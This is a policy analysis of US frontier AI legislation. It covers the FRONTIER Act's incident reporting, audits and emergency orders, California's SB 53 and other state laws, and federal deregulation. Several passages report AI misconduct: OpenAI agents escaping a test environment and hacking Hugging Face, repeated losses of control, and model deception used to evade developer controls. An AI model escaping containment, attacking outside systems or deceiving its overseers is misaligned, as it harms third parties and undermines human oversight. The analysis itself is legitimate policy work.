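The bill covers few risks as well as few companies. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving help with a biological or cyber weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The bill does not cover discrimination, pricing or lost jobs.

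A large developer would have to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. Ignoring its own framework would violate federal law, while today it usually means only breaking a voluntary commitment. The developer would choose most of the contents, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set minimum requirements within 180 days, a tight deadline for a rule that must go through notice and comment. Bullock asked for something similar to these minimum requirements after reading xAI's cursory framework.

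The bill provides for two kinds of outside check. A compliance auditor determines whether the developer did what it promised in its framework. The developer picks and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. For a very large developer, a licensed verification organization also assesses whether the promises were good enough, and it reports at least every six months.

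The developer hires this organization too, so Bullock's worry about auditors competing to please their clients still applies. But the Under Secretary must revoke the organization's license if models it verified prove inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. That gives the organization a good reason to document the problems it finds. The threat of losing its license matters more because the bill shields it from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

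Safety measures would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a weaker standard than the word "adequate" suggests. Suppose a model brings benefits of $5 billion a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion accident. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so the model passes. Read literally, the definition would let it pass even if a $20 million precaution could remove the danger. A better test would also compare the benefit of each further precaution with its cost.

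When the verifier recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The developer sends the opinion to the Under Secretary. No clause clearly requires the developer to make the corrections. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license," and a determined official might read that as a power to order corrections. A developer would probably challenge that reading, given the recent Supreme Court decisions on agency power.

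A reluctant Commerce Department could also keep this part of the law from taking effect by never licensing a verification organization. Very large developers do not have to hire one until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for clients. If Commerce takes the full 180 days to write its licensing rules and grants that license on the last day, the duty begins about 18 months after enactment. The framework, the compliance audit and the incident reports do not depend on licensing in this way.

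### What counts as an incident, and who can sue

A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
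- loss of control of the model
- deception by the model to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

The break-in at the water utility probably does not qualify. The intruder used the model from outside, nobody stole its weights, and the developer did not lose control of it in any obvious sense. If the utility caught the intruder before anyone fell ill, no catastrophe occurred. Even the poisoning of 40 households might not count as one, depending on how many people lived in them and how badly they were hurt. Regulators could learn a great deal from near misses, but the bill leaves out most of those caused by a customer's misuse.

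Each violation of the reporting duties carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that published its framework 60 days late could owe up to $60 million. The penalty for failing to register is lower, at $10,000 a day. The US Attorney General can sue, and so can any state attorney general who has opted in to receive the reports, so enforcement would not depend entirely on the federal government's willingness to act. But a state's suit stops while a federal suit over the same violations is pending, so the Justice Department could take over a case by filing its own suit.

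The sponsors left out the June draft's whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls these the draft's best provision because they covered the whole industry, employees could not sign them away, and they did not expire. Under the July bill, anyone, including a developer's employees, may report an incident to the Under Secretary in confidence, but nothing in the bill stops the developer from firing an employee who does. ARI made the same criticism in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Restoring the protections would burden developers little, and the duty to report works badly if only executives can safely report.

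### The power to stop a model

Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could order the suspension or restriction of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The order could cover development and internal use as well as release. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making new findings.

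A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. Except on constitutional claims, no court may review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. A mistaken order could keep a model off the market for 45 days before any judge examined the facts, which would cost about $160 million at the illustrative rate of $25 million a week. If the Secretary simply let the order lapse, it would never receive ordinary court review, though the Secretary could not issue a similar order without materially different facts.

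Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully disobeyed one could go to prison for up to ten years.

Section 8 would also restrain the government, because it would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This partly answers Bullock's and Londoño's complaints about the Fable 5 restrictions. But the restraint depends on the official's reason for acting. An official who barred foreign users to protect American technology could argue that section 8 did not apply and use export controls as before. Courts would have to determine the official's real reason.

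### From a ceiling to a floor

The July bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. The ban has no end date, unlike the one in the June draft, which would have lasted three years. States would keep their general laws, their laws protecting minors, their rules for people and businesses that use AI, and control over their own purchases.

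The clause targets closely related laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The word "new" makes the clause's effect on these laws less certain. California could argue that duties already in force when Congress acts are not new. A developer would answer that any duty beyond the federal ones is new, citing the sponsors' summary.

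A more serious problem is that the ban covers more companies than the duties do. For the ban alone, the bill defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size. A company whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would have no duty to report an incident to the federal government, and no state could require it to report one either. It is arguable whether the same gap exists for disclosure and audits. The bill defines catastrophic risk as something that only frontier models pose, so a state could argue that its rules for smaller models concern some other risk.

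Trahan's November revision seems to close this gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the revision changes the clause to "floor preemption," so more protective state laws would survive. Trahan released only a section-by-section summary, with full text to follow, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The full text had not appeared ten days later, so the July bill remains the only version of the FRONTIER Act with statutory wording.

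That wording will matter, because a state law can be stricter than the federal one in some respects and looser in others. Suppose a state gives developers 15 days to report an incident, rather than the federal 72 hours, but also requires them to report near misses, which the federal rule does not. If the floor applies to each provision separately, the near-miss duty would survive. If a court has to decide whether the state law as a whole is more protective, nobody can be sure in advance whether it would.

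The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 alone. Its estimate depends on its own assumptions and has very little bearing on the FRONTIER Act, because even the July version would have left most state rules on how people use AI in place.

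### Other proposals

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Their bill also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it puts the Energy Department in charge. Before deploying a covered system, developers would have to join the department's testing program and give it the information it requested. Those who didn't would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill goes beyond disclosure by requiring developers to take part in testing, but it does not create a license, because it sets no score that a model must reach.

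The White House published its own legislative framework on 20 March 2026. It asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard," Broadband Breakfast reported. The framework is a set of recommendations to Congress, so it does not bind developers.

OpenAI and Anthropic both accept federal testing, subject to the limits on officials already described.

In the House, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have outlined a SAFE AI Act, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have a bill on shutting down AI systems. Congress could require each developer to be able to turn off its own models, which would be a narrow technical duty. Or it could let an official order a model to be shut down, which would require standards of evidence and a way to appeal, like those in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act.

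| Proposal | Who is covered | Main duties | Enforcement | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Reportedly, companies with over $500 million a year in AI revenue | Frameworks, incident reports, outside verification, whistleblower protection | Civil penalties | Three-year ban on state rules for AI development |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Model reports and incident reports; frameworks and audits for larger developers | Commerce and federal and state attorneys general; up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Permanent ceiling in three areas |
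| Trahan's November revision | Full text to follow | Full text to follow | Full text to follow | Floor |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Developers of systems above 10^26 operations | Join federal testing before deployment | Energy Department program; at least $1 million a day | No preemption clause |
| White House framework | Nobody until Congress acts | None by itself | None by itself | One national standard |
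| OpenAI | Frontier developers | Federal evaluation with a deadline | No penalty for release if the government is late | Preemption once federal law covers the same risks |
| Anthropic | Above 10^25 operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending a year | Testing, disclosure and outside evaluation | A regulator with restricted powers | Preemption only for functions that a strong federal law takes over |

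The June draft's disclosure and reporting duties are limited rules, and so are the FRONTIER Act's requirements for reports, frameworks and compliance audits. The Act's requirements would bind a handful of companies, and none of them would let an official decide whether a model is safe enough. The licensed assessments are less limited, because an outsider would judge the substance of a developer's precautions. The emergency orders go well beyond a limited rule, even with their short time limits, and so does any proposal that would make release wait for government testing.

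Congress could enact the reporting duties in section 4 without the emergency powers in section 8, so a member who distrusts the Commerce Secretary need not reject the whole bill. Enacting only the reporting duties would be enough to disprove the prediction.

### Which models a threshold misses

All of these duties depend on which models and companies the law covers. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training. Many used "considerably less," according to a passage that a LessWrong user quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). The same user cited a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. The FRONTIER Act also counts that stage,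 so Kaplan's figure can be compared with the Act's threshold.

Kaplan did not say which models are on which side. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the statement was consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models being above 10^26, and guessed that several Opus models, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8, were below it. The table applies two simple tests to a Fable model, Opus 4.8 and three invented companies, on the assumption that Nesov is right.

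| Developer and model | Training operations | Developer's yearly AI revenue | Test of 10^26 operations | Test of $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, a Fable model | Assumed above 10^26 | Far above $500 million | Covered | Covered |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | Assumed below 10^26 | Far above $500 million | Missed | Covered |
| Laboratory with nothing on sale | 3 × 10^26 | $0 | Covered | Missed |
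| Efficient start-up | 8 × 10^25 | $40 million | Missed | Missed |
| Business software company | 10^24 | $2 billion | Missed | Covered |

The compute test excludes Opus 4.8 and the start-up's model, even though either might be more capable than an older model above the threshold. The revenue test excludes the laboratory, whose model could be the most dangerous in the table. It also covers the software company, which would have to write a framework about biological weapons for a model that might only sort invoices.

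Covering companies instead of models helps only if the companies' duties extend to all of their risky models. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic would count as a frontier developer because of its Fable model. But its framework would have to cover only its frontier models, and it would have to report only incidents involving those models. If thieves copied the weights of Opus 4.8, which is not a frontier model under the Act, Anthropic would not have to report the theft to the federal government. The Secretary could not use an emergency order against that model either. A law that covered companies and applied their duties to every model that might pose a catastrophic risk would require Anthropic to report the theft.

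No company test in these proposals would cover the start-up, unless it spent far more than its revenue suggests. Anthropic's proposed test does better with the other companies. It would cover Anthropic and exclude the software company, whose model is below 10^25 operations. It would also cover the laboratory if its research spending exceeded $1 billion a year. The FRONTIER Act's size tests require both high revenue and high spending, which creates the gap that King found. The laboratory would have to report incidents and describe each model it released, but it would not need a safety framework or an audit. Requiring either one instead of both would close the gap, but it would also bring in some companies that have high revenue and spend little on AI, which a spending test alone would avoid.

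Whether a model is covered can also depend on how the law counts operations. The FRONTIER Act adds the operations used in later modifications to those used in the original training run. If a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then makes two updates of 2.5 × 10^25 each, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 after the second update, and the model becomes a frontier model. This makes it harder to avoid the law by dividing the training into stages. But when a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs, the definition does not mention the operations used to train the larger one. The sponsors clearly knew about that technique, since an emergency order against a model would normally extend to later models trained on its outputs.

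If more efficient training halved the computing needed to reach a given level of ability each year, a model as capable as one that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today would take only 10^26 in two years. The bill covers only models above its computing threshold, so it would not cover the later model. It requires the Under Secretary to consider such advances when reviewing the thresholds, but, as King noted, the Under Secretary may only raise them.

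Congress could try to measure ability more directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, through which models learn much of their skill at coding and science, so a developer could make a model considerably more dangerous at that stage without changing its loss.

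A more practical rule would use spending to decide which companies must test their models, and the test results to decide which models need more protection. The FRONTIER Act already requires large developers to set risk thresholds and test their frontier models against them. Extending that duty to their other capable models would not require a new agency or kind of measurement, though the law would still not cover a small company with an unusually efficient method.

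## What state laws, one federal law and voluntary promises have done

Companies and states have tried several of the duties in these bills. In 2023 leading AI companies promised the Biden White House that they would test their models and protect the weights. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. Trump signed a narrow federal law against intimate deepfakes in May 2025. This record is short, and much of it concerns documents rather than accidents, but it gives some idea of how companies might respond to a limited federal rule.

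### The promises of 2023

Sixteen companies signed the White House commitments: seven in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple a year later. The eight promises ranged from red-team testing to watermarks on AI-generated images. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the companies kept them. It splits the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the commitments' wording and scores them using public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

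The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did well where a promise suited them anyway. All 16 reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits its description of the companies' scores.)

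A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly, and a company with excellent security has good reason to keep the details from thieves. Other scores are too high. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because half of the companies made no images or audio and passed automatically. The study is therefore better evidence of how well outsiders could check the promises than of how well companies kept them, and it shows that outsiders could not check them well. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report on what they have done, perhaps six months after making a commitment.

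The effect of the promises is also hard to determine. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74%, and the other companies averaged 41%. The first seven signatories also scored much higher than the next eight. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, many of the high scores reflect what these companies would have done without the White House. The study did not compare the signatories with similar companies that made no promises.

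Most leading developers went further after a 2024 summit in Seoul and published safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored twelve of these against 65 criteria for managing risk. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

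These scores depend a lot on who sets the criteria. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, while another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A company with a poor framework may still handle its models well. But the frameworks were in roughly this state when California made them compulsory.

### What the three state laws require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest requirements for "large" developers. According to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), a large developer is one that earns more than $500 million a year together with its affiliates. All revenue counts, so a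 company that earns little from AI can still qualify because of its other businesses.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also publish reports on their new frontier models, and they may not punish employees who raise certain safety concerns, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes. A developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours to tell law enforcement if the threat is imminent, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 53*.

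New York's RAISE Act also uses a revenue threshold of $500 million, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the state has already opened registration. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor will check whether a developer follows its own policies, much like the compliance auditor in the FRONTIER Act.

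These state laws reduce the extra cost of a similar federal rule. From January 2027, a developer that must report incidents to New York within 72 hours will need staff who can recognize an incident and write it up in that time. If Congress then required the same report by the same deadline, the company would mostly be sending another copy. The saving would be smaller if the two laws defined an incident differently.

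Other states may follow. CSIS found the same emphasis on published frameworks in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can (*Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

### SB 53's first year

Major AI developers were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53. The California Legislature wrote into the law that they "have already voluntarily established" the practice. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and real cases, reproduces the passage. The legislature found that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail, and its remedy in *California SB 53* (2025) was "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting."

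For the largest companies, then, the law mainly changed what happens if they stop publishing or ignore what they published. It also led to some new documents, such as Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose promise to explain material changes within 30 days closely follows the law's wording. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the framework had gone through four versions by July 2026. Anthropic lists the changes between versions but has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so nobody outside the company can check the list.

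The first public dispute about compliance came within six weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent behavior such as deception or sabotage of safety research. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project said the model had reached the high-risk level but OpenAI did not appear to have used those safeguards. OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model.

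This exposes a weakness in any law that enforces a company's own rules. The company writes the rules and later explains what they meant, and vague wording makes a violation harder to prove. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for frameworks would help only if they made developers state precisely what triggers each safeguard.

The law's reporting duty failed in an important case in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Pho that Newsom should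 have signed the earlier one.

The FRONTIER Act's clause on loss of control has no such condition. The Act would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack within 72 hours if the agents ran on a model above the compute threshold. The definition of an incident matters more than the choice between 72 hours and 15 days, because a short deadline does not help when the law does not cover the event.

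Nobody outside the government can count the incidents that developers reported, because the California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's public records law. The exemption protects sensitive details but also hides how well the system works. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, is due to start publishing anonymized summaries in 2027. Officials may already have learned a good deal from other incidents.

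*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out the law, describes learning as its main purpose. The evidence companies disclose is supposed to inform later laws. The state still has to decide how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports need attention first. Some contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the incident reports, so they know the system well but are not neutral about it. By the report's own standard, the law's first year was disappointing, because the law did not require the year's best-known AI incident to be reported.

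The cost of compliance is harder to judge than these failures. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a month after the attack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which suggests that the company doesn't find the law ruinous. But OpenAI is one of the companies best able to afford compliance, and it had just suffered an embarrassing failure. Its request is therefore weak evidence about the burden on a developer that has only just passed $500 million in revenue.

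### Companies can rewrite their promises

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework but allows the developer to change it. If a change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. To study how developers revise their frameworks, Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks that could still be found and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered something important, such as who must act, what triggers the duty or how binding it is.

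Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI "substantially accelerating" research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. A later version dropped the figure and referred only to "historical rates," although the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had committed to continue enabling outside research and government access. The next version left this to OpenAI's discretion, and its twelve-item list of changes did not mention this.

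Weakening a commitment can be an improvement, since a developer may find that a test is useless or that a threshold no longer fits how its models work. Readers can judge this only if they know about the change, and often they would not. Eight of the revisions came with some account from the company. From those accounts, readers could not have fully identified 64% of the material changes, and for 30% they would not have learned even what type of commitment had changed. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Readers could not have fully identified 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

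Zhu also compared revisions from before and after SB 53 took effect:

| | Before 1 January 2026 | After 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions with a company account | 3 | 5 |
| Material changes not fully identified | 60% | 67% |
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened them | 78% | 72% |

Eight revisions are far too few to show that the law made things worse, or that it had no effect. The companies in the two columns are mostly different, and European rules changed in the same period. The law also gave little reason to expect an improvement, because it requires developers to explain why a framework changed but not to list what changed. A developer could comply fully and still leave readers to compare two long documents line by line.

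xAI did not publish even a general account of its revisions. Between December 2025 and June 2026 it made 44 changes that Zhu classed as material. SB 53 does not define a "material modification," so this does not prove that xAI broke the law, but it is an obvious case for the attorney general to examine.

The figures on weakened commitments are more reliable than those on changes that were not properly announced. Language models did much of the coding, and only Zhu checked it by hand. When two other models recoded a sample of 50 commitments, they agreed closely with Zhu about how each had changed, but much less about whether the company had properly announced the change. Most disagreements were about announcements that named a type of change without saying what had changed. This does not much affect Zhu's proposal to make developers list each material change and say whether it strengthens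 or weakens the commitment.

A federal rule that requires frameworks should also require a marked-up copy of each revision and a short list of the important changes. This would cost very little. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies for most revisions of its main framework, though not for the largest, in which Zhu counted 86 material changes.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Ball and NetChoice argue that existing law can deal with many harms from AI, and California is now testing that argument in court. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the claims rest on general state law. Bonta accuses the company of being a public nuisance and of violating the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair and unlawful business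 practices.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it was testing, used a test environment that it knew was flawed, missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and deceived the public about these risks. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable." OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. It points out that it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organizations. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

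The suit does show that a state can act fairly quickly without a special AI law. Bonta's office opened its investigation in September and had served a subpoena by early October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The office sued about four months after the attack. Hugging Face had not agreed to OpenAI's terms or taken part in its test, so the case also concerns the kind of outsider the externalities argument is meant to protect.

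But the investigation also shows a gap in existing law. Smalley reports that the state alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then refused to give full details. Bonta says the company answered subpoenas largely with public blog posts and redacted messages. If this is true, an attorney general with subpoena power and a large staff could not get the basic facts months after the event. If the law had required OpenAI to report each loss of control, the state would have had at least an outline of those facts without a lawsuit.

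The penalties are small for a company of OpenAI's size. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation, which would total $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, the total would be $80 million. The court may well count differently, for instance by the number of people misled, which could make the total far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to repay money that people and organizations lost, and to be ordered to stop the practices. The order could change how OpenAI tests its models more than the fines would.

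Part of California's case depends on what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards. A developer that said nothing would be harder to accuse of deception. Even if California wins, suits of this kind can make saying nothing look safer, unless another law requires disclosure.

California is also acting outside the suit. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He has also signed SB 813, which sets up a system for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. In November, the state published recommendations that go much further, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).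 Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and expand incident reporting. It could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Each recommendation will bind developers only if California turns it into law.

California is therefore revising its approach less than a year after SB 53 took effect. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) anticipated something like this and warned, as Bullock did, that Congress would be slower than a state to fix an outdated law. The missed Hugging Face attack makes that warning a strong argument against copying SB 53's definitions into a federal ceiling.

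### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The best evidence that Trump will sign a narrow federal rule is that he signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025. The Senate passed it unanimously and the House by 409 votes to 2. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic images made with AI. It also gives victims a quick way to have the images removed.

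The removal duty applies to websites and apps that mainly host what users post. They had one year to set up a request process, so the duty began on 19 May 2026. A victim sends a signed request that identifies the image and states that it was published without consent. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

The FTC enforces this duty. Congress treated a platform's failure to comply as a violation of an existing type of FTC rule, which carries civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. A platform that ignored 100 valid requests could owe over $5 million. The FTC did not have to write a new rule first, so the administration's dislike of rulemaking could not delay the duty. Sponsors of a frontier AI law could likewise write the main duties into the statute itself.

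It will be difficult to tell how well the Act works. It does not require platforms to publish how many images they remove in time, which would be the most useful figure. A small number of FTC cases could mean that platforms comply or that the agency is not looking for violations. The Act may cause platforms to remove lawful images, because it protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, while a platform that wrongly leaves an image up risks a penalty. Civil liberties groups warned about this before the Act passed.

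The Act comes close to contradicting the prediction that Washington would not regulate AI, but its removal duty binds the companies that host images, not those that build models. A developer may still offer a model that can produce the images the Act covers, as long as it does not knowingly publish them itself. A company that owns both a social network and an image generator must remove the images from the network, but the removal duty does not require it to change the generator.

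The Act shows that this administration's opposition to regulation has exceptions. The harm it addresses had identifiable victims, and the bill had support from the First Lady, Melania Trump, and almost no opponents in Congress. Supporters of a law on catastrophic risk can point to few victims so far, and such a law would impose costs directly on the companies that the administration wants to help. Trump's signature on the Act is therefore only weak evidence that he would sign the FRONTIER Act.

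### The December 2025 order against state laws

Trump has been far less willing to accept rules from the states. After the Senate voted down a moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, he tried to restrain the states without Congress. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the main parts of his order of 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that are more than "minimally burdensome," and the Commerce Department to list the laws it objected to. States with such laws could also lose money from a federal broadband program and other grants.

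Each method has a legal weakness. The task force has to win in court, and would have to rely mainly on the Constitution, because Congress has passed no frontier safety statute that a law like SB 53 could conflict with. Congress also sets the conditions for federal grants, so a state threatened with losing funding could argue that the president may not add a condition of his own.

The White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. But the order's exemption for child safety applies to what the White House would ask Congress to preempt, and does not clearly bind the task force. It also does not mention frontier safety laws, so those of California, New York and Illinois remained possible targets.

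Six months later, the Associated Press found no sign that the administration had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money from one. State legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, and some sponsors were Republicans. Illinois's SB 315 passed almost unanimously. Asked about Trump's threat, the bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press, "I don’t know if you’ve met Illinois, but we’re pretty independent." The governor signed the bill in July.

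The order may still have had effects that a count of the bills introduced would not show. Some legislators may have dropped or weakened a bill to avoid a fight over broadband money. ABC News reports that states had already moved away from broad laws on matters such as bias in AI systems, partly because governors vetoed bills they thought too hard on the industry. But those vetoes began well before the order.

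The order did not stop the states from regulating frontier safety. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later in December 2025, and California and Illinois have since added requirements for auditors. The forecasters who expected the states to regulate were right. The largest developers will soon have to follow three state laws whether or not Congress acts, which gives them a stronger reason to want a federal statute. The White House also concluded that its own powers were not enough, and in March 2026 it asked Congress to preempt state laws.

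## The record of AI rulemaking in the cabinet departments

Trump has found it much easier to restrain his own departments than the states. In early 2025, orders from him and his budget office made almost every new federal rule harder to issue, whatever its subject. These orders help explain what happened to the few AI rules that Biden's departments had started.

### Ten repeals for each new rule

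Trump signed the ten-for-one order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), on 31 January 2025. It requires a department that proposes a new rule to name at least ten existing rules to repeal and to offset the new rule's cost with savings from repeals. From fiscal year 2026, the OMB director also gives each agency a yearly cost allowance, which can be above or below zero. An agency may exceed its allowance only if the law requires it or the director approves in writing.

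That March, Jeffrey Clark, then the acting head of OIRA, supplied the working definitions in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025). A new rule requires ten repeals only if it is "significant" and imposes costs, but a repeal counts toward the ten even if it isn't significant. Withdrawing a guidance document or shortening a government form can also count as a repeal.

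Suppose the Commerce Department wants a new rule requiring AI developers to report incidents. Its officials would have to:

1. Put the rule on the Unified Agenda, the government's published list of planned rules, or get the OMB director's written approval to go ahead without listing it.
2. Ask OIRA whether the rule is significant, and request any exemption before the White House review.
3. Estimate the cost, and find ten repeals and enough savings anywhere in the department.
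4. Take the rule through notice and comment and both White House reviews.
5. Complete the repeals by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September, or send the OMB director a plan for catching up within 30 days.

The first step can take a while. The agenda usually appears twice a year, but American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026) notes that the edition of 3 July 2026 was the first since September 2025.

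The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not block the AI rule by showing that Commerce had repealed only nine others. The OMB director enforces the order and can waive it.

### A reporting rule that costs $50 million a year

Clark told agencies to add up a rule's costs over its whole life and convert them to their value in 2024, discounting later costs by 7% a year. If the AI rule costs $50 million a year for ten years, starting in 2027, the total is $500 million before discounting and about $307 million after. If the rule never expires, the discounted total is about $624 million.

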